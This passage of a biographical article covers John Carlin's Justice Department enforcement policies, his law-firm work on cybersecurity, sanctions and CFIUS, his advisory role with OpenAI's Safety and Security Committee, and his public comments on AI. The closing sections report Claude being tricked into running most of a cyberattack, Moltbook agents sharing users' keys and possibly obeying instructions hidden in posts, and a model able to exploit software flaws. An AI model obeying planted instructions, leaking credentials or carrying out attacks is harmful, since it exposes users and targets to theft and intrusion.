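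He said prosecutors still had to be willing to bring difficult cases, because a company would spend money on obeying the law only if it thought it might otherwise face charges. The fear of losing would matter little to the department's leaders, he said, as long as the facts and the law supported the case and a jury would more likely than not convict.

The department planned to add a squad of FBI agents to work full-time with its fraud prosecutors. It would also make more use of data analysis, which had already helped find insider trading and health care fraud, and would expect companies to use similar methods to look for wrongdoing by their own staff.

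Prosecutors often agree not to charge a company, or to delay a charge, if it pays a penalty and changes its conduct. Carlin also warned companies with such agreements that breaking them could bring a heavier punishment than the original offense. He added that the department was "not rooting for companies to fail".

In 2016, Carlin's division had introduced a program that offered better treatment to companies that reported their own criminal violations of sanctions and export controls. The software company SAP became the first to win an agreement under it in April 2021. SAP had reported its violations, cooperated and spent more than $27 million on fixing the problems. The government did not fine it or appoint an outside monitor, and only required it to give up the profit from the violations. Carlin presented the case as proof that the program worked, but one agreement in five years is weak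 evidence that companies found the offer attractive.

Lawyers who defend companies took the speech seriously. In *Carlin Speech Signals DOJ White Collar Enforcement Priorities*, Andres, Asonye and colleagues thought it showed the main steps a new administration could take quickly: announce tougher enforcement, change policies, set up task forces and add resources. Three weeks later Monaco announced the formal changes. Companies that wanted credit for cooperating would have to identify everyone involved in the misconduct, and prosecutors would consider a company's full record of past offenses. She also made it easier for prosecutors to require an outside monitor.

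### Cryptocurrency and Russian sanctions

Carlin devoted much of the October speech to cryptocurrency, which criminals were using for ransoms, drug sales and money laundering. He said the department did not want to discourage its legitimate uses. The department planned to focus on the point where criminals exchange digital money for ordinary currency. Exchanges that handle these trades would have to check their customers' identities as banks do, and prosecutors would pursue those who helped criminals cash out.

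Carlin promised announcements about a new structure for this work, and the next day Monaco announced the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team. In February 2022 the department arrested a married couple, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, and accused them of conspiring to launder cryptocurrency that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Jaeger (2022) reported that the stolen currency had grown in value to about $4.5 billion. Carlin contributed to the policy, but he isn't known to have contributed to that investigation.

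Carlin said in October 2021 that the department had about 150 open investigations into violations of sanctions and export controls, many more than a couple of years earlier. About 70% involved Iran, China, Russia or North Korea. He argued that sanctions were one of America's strongest weapons because so much international trade uses the dollar, but that prosecutors were needed to enforce them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this work much more urgent. On March 2 Garland announced Task Force KleptoCapture, which brought agencies together to enforce the new sanctions and export controls on Russia. The Department of Justice said the task force was led by the deputy attorney general's office, where Carlin was the most senior aide, though this does not show which decisions were his. By late April, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sanctions Turn Into New Priority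 for Justice Department* (2022), officials were describing sanctions evasion as a central focus of their work on business crime.

### Departure

The department announced on April 28, 2022, that Carlin would leave that summer. Monaco said he had "always made it clear" that he would serve only for a limited time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-MoFo Partner Carlin to Leave Senior Justice Department Role* (2022). At the time of the announcement, an internal advisory group was still working on further recommendations about corporate crime. Monaco published the resulting policies in September, the month Carlin left.

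## What has Carlin done at Paul, Weiss, and how did he come to advise OpenAI?

Paul, Weiss announced on October 11, 2022, that Carlin had joined the firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Security Official Carlin Joins Paul Weiss in Washington* (2022). He became a litigation partner in Washington and co-head of the cybersecurity and data protection practice. Security Magazine named his co-heads as Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary, and Jeannie Rhee, a former federal prosecutor. By 2026 Carlin chaired that practice and the national security practice, and Lawdragon also lists him as co-chair of the investigations group.

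In Paul, Weiss's announcement, Carlin said he would help clients deal with hacking, national security problems and "a rigorous enforcement environment". He had helped create that environment, having urged prosecutors a year earlier to bring harder cases against companies. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, called him "the architect of the modern cybersecurity regulatory regime", though Monaco, Congress and several agencies shared that work. In 2021 the Revolving Door Project had worried about corporate lawyers going into government. His return to a law firm raises a similar concern, because clients were paying partly for his knowledge of how officials make decisions.

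### Hacked companies and foreign deals

Paul, Weiss's 2024 biography of Carlin lists 28 of his matters but names the client in only three: OpenAI, the networking company Sandvine, and the Kraft Group with its football team, the New England Patriots. The list is advertising for the firm. It rarely gives results, and outsiders cannot check most of it, but it shows what this kind of lawyer does.

Much of Carlin's job after a cyberattack is coordination. When someone got into a private equity firm's email, he coordinated the technical investigation and worked out what the law required the firm to do about the exposed data. For an aerospace manufacturer hit by malicious software, he oversaw the repair of its systems, wrote to government authorities and helped decide how the company would communicate about the attack. He dealt with senior officials and law enforcement for a telecommunications company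 caught up in what Paul, Weiss calls one of the largest cybersecurity incidents ever. He had described this arrangement to the House Intelligence Committee in 2017.

Carlin helps some clients prepare for attacks. He advised a financial institution on a "tabletop exercise", a rehearsal in which executives talk through an imaginary attack. He also represents clients in court, as in the Kraft Group matter, a proposed class action over the alleged sharing of data about users of a customer app. Chambers, which ranks lawyers, describes a practice of ransomware cases, incident response and class actions under wiretapping laws. It rates him more modestly than his firm does, placing him in the fifth band of its global guide for American cybersecurity lawyers.

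Companies also ask how far they may go in pursuing someone who steals their files. In February 2026, Carlin discussed beacons, which are files that signal their location after they are stolen (Paul, Weiss, *Legal Questions Emerging Around Active Defense Against Cyberattacks*, 2026). He thought a company that used a beacon to damage the thief's computer could violate the federal law against hacking. He considered the law unclear on beacons that only report their location.

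The foreign investment work draws on his time at the National Security Division, which handled the Justice Department's part in CFIUS reviews. When a foreign company wants to buy an American one, lawyers have to decide whether to notify CFIUS. They also explain the deal to the committee and negotiate any conditions it wants. Carlin advised a foreign steelmaker acquiring an American company, and helped an American investment manager get approval to sell a minority stake to an Asian company. CFIUS can also examine deals that nobody reported, and Carlin was due to join a conference panel on that subject in April 2026 (Paul, Weiss' *John Carlin and Josh Thompson to Discuss Enforcement Trends* (2026)).

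### Sandvine and the Entity List

The best-documented of these matters involves Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment inspects internet traffic as it passes through a network. Internet providers can use it to manage traffic, but governments can also use it to censor websites or spy on people.

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List, a list of companies, organizations and people that the government has reason to believe are acting, or may act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a license to send them American goods and technology covered by the export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), customers had used Sandvine's products for mass web monitoring and censorship, and to target activists and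 dissidents, in some cases with commercial spyware. Freifeld and Shepardson (2024) reported in *UPDATE 1-US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms* that the allegations concerned Egypt's government. Access Now also named Belarus and Russia in *Proceed with caution* (2024).

Sandvine then hired Paul, Weiss. Carlin and another partner, Robert Britton, led a team that included specialists in restructuring, tax and antitrust. Paul, Weiss said the team's task was to help Sandvine identify changes to its business and management and to argue the company's case to officials. Getting Sandvine off the list was difficult because any one of the departments that voted on it could block the removal. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, joined in some cases by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

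The government removed it on October 21, 2024, after eight months. By then Sandvine had changed its leadership and ownership, left 32 countries and begun leaving 24 more. It had also created an ethics committee to examine business decisions and promised one percent of its profits to digital rights groups. Paul, Weiss called the removal "extremely rare" and said its efforts had succeeded.

Access Now welcomed the changes but thought the removal might be premature. It came about a month after Sandvine announced its plans, and the company had until the end of 2025 to finish leaving the 24 countries. The group wanted a probation period with public reports, and it credited investors with driving the change in ownership. Its objection is strong, because the government gave up its most powerful means of pressure before Sandvine had completed the promised reforms. The Commerce Department said when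 it announced the removal that it and the State Department would monitor the company closely, and one of its officials called recognizing a company's change just as critical as restricting trade. Carlin was one of the two lawyers in charge, but his influence can't be separated from that of the investors, the rights groups and the listing itself.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced on May 28, 2024, that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Two leaders of the company's research on controlling future AI systems, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that month. Leike had complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*. The company had also just begun training its next major model.

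OpenAI (2024) gave the committee 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board. The company said it would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. It also said it would "retain and consult with" outside experts to support this work, naming Carlin and Rob Joyce, a former government cybersecurity official who was already advising it on security.

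OpenAI did not say how it found Carlin or why it chose him, but the most likely reason is his experience. A company with valuable AI models has to worry about foreign governments stealing them, and Carlin had spent years investigating state-backed hacking and then advising its corporate victims. He also knew how boards and government agencies deal with each other after an attack.

Carlin's position gave him no power over OpenAI's decisions. He advised the safety committee, which could only advise the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024).

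Critics focused on the committee's membership. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported concerns that a panel made up entirely of insiders would provide little or no independent oversight. John Bambenek, a security consultant, told Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) that he saw no outside involvement and feared an "echo chamber". He described the members as OpenAI employees or executives, which was only partly right, since three of the nine, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, were outside directors. The other six, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, worked for the company and were supposed to examine their own work.

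OpenAI could cite Carlin and Joyce in response to criticism that nobody from outside was involved. But IT Brew, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had not said how many experts it would consult or how much influence they would have over the committee. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the committee would have to consider an expert's advice, or whether anyone would learn if it rejected that advice.

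### What OpenAI published

The company released the results on September 16, 2024, three weeks after the 90 days ended. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it said it was adopting recommendations in five areas:

- **Governance:** the committee would become an independent body of the board, with authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.
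- **Security:** OpenAI would restrict more tightly which information people inside the company could reach, hire more staff for round-the-clock monitoring and keep investing in the protection of its research and products.
- **Openness:** it would look for more ways to explain its safety work.
- **Outside testing:** it would seek more independent tests of its models and work with government agencies.
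- **Launch rules:** it would create a single framework with clear criteria for releasing a model, which the committee would have to approve.

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the five other employees were no longer members. A Fortune article (2024) interpreted Altman's removal as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

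These changes addressed much of the criticism about insiders, but the question about the outside experts remained open because OpenAI did not name Carlin or Joyce in the September update or explain what they had contributed.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that allowed the change. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who until 2021 led OpenAI's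 work on making AI systems follow human intentions.

### Carlin's contribution

The only account of what Carlin did for OpenAI comes from his firm. His Paul, Weiss biography says he advised OpenAI on "enhancing the company's security and AI safety programs" by giving cybersecurity advice and "developing recommendations" for the new committee. OpenAI had announced only that it planned to consult him, and the biography suggests he did more than answer occasional questions. But it is unclear from the wording whether he wrote recommendations for the committee to consider or helped draft the ones it sent to the board.

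No published recommendation can be traced to him. The closest match to his earlier work is a proposal in the security section for an information sharing and analysis center, through which AI companies would tell each other about hacking threats. OpenAI said it was "carefully evaluating" the idea. Carlin could plausibly have suggested it, since he tried to get companies to share such information when he was at the National Security Division. But other industries already had such centers, and Joyce, Nakasone or OpenAI's own head of security could just as easily have suggested one.

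It is also unclear whether the work continues. The firm's description dates from 2024, when the committee was "newly established", and OpenAI's original request concerned a 90-day review. That review ended long ago, but security advice could have continued, and neither a lawyer nor a client has to announce when an engagement ends.

### What has Carlin said about AI?

Carlin has said little publicly about AI while at Paul, Weiss, and nearly all of it concerns hacking. His first known public discussion of AI at the firm was a podcast on May 30, 2023, a year before OpenAI named him as an adviser. He interviewed Chris Inglis, the former and first US national cyber director, and CAFE (2023) summarized Inglis's views on AI-assisted hacking, competition with China and Russia, and election misinformation. In March 2025 Carlin joined a discussion of AI-driven threats at a forum for corporate security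 executives, but the firm's notice, Paul, Weiss' *John Carlin Discusses AI-Driven Cyber Threats at Cambridge Forum* (2025), does not quote him.

That November the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had tricked its Claude model into helping them attack about 30 targets, and that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work itself. Paul, Weiss discussed the attack in a memo to clients, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), which listed Carlin first among four lawyers to contact. The lawyers warned that such tools would let less skilled hackers carry out difficult attacks, and advised companies to use AI in their own defenses. They also told AI developers to expect American and allied governments to take an interest in what foreign users did with their products, and to learn the surveillance laws that officials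 would rely on. Carlin's old division had supervised the use of one of those laws, but the memo does not show which points were his.

Carlin made his longest statement on March 5, 2026, in *Moltbook, Part 2*, a podcast from his firm, Paul, Weiss. Moltbook was a social network for AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks for their users. Its creator had said that AI wrote all the code. Researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed key in that code that let anyone read and change material across the whole site. The flaw exposed more than a million credentials. Some users had also given their agents keys to other services, including OpenAI's, and the agents had shared them in private messages, so the flaw could also let a thief into users' accounts on those services.

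Carlin was more worried about what an attacker could write than what one could read, because thousands of agents might read a post and obey instructions hidden in it. He compared the danger to a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers that a criminal directs at one target, and to WannaCry, ransomware linked to North Korea that spread between computers without human help. The WannaCry comparison is imperfect because that program exploited a flaw in the computers it reached, whereas an agent has to accept the hidden instruction and have enough access to act on it. But Carlin was concerned that users were giving their agents such access.

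He also talked about finding out who was responsible, a theme from his years in government. If nobody could tell whether an agent, its owner or a criminal was behind an action, he said, "you're flying blind". He advised companies to keep their systems off Moltbook, block it on work devices and give employees clear rules. He said people who wanted to experiment at home should use a separate computer. He called this approach "sequencing innovation responsibly" and denied that it was hostile to new technology. He did not mention in the podcast that he had advised OpenAI.

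The following month he commented twice on Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was then holding back because it could find and exploit software flaws. On April 10 he told CNBC that society needed a new way to fix such flaws on a large scale. He was especially concerned about small businesses, which lack the money and staff of the largest companies (Paul, Weiss' *New Cybersecurity Framework Necessary to Combat AI-Driven Attacks, John Carlin Tells CNBC* (2026)). In an April 22 article, he warned about old equipment and software that no one can repair anymore. He said criminals with a tool like Mythos would not need to choose the most valuable target, because they could attack thousands at once (Paul, Weiss' *John Carlin Discusses Anthropic’s Mythos with Cybersecurity Law Report* (2026)).

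These comments show some change in emphasis. As a government official, Carlin had argued that defenses could never be enough and that the country also had to punish hackers. In April 2026 he was mainly asking how to repair vulnerable systems before attacks came.
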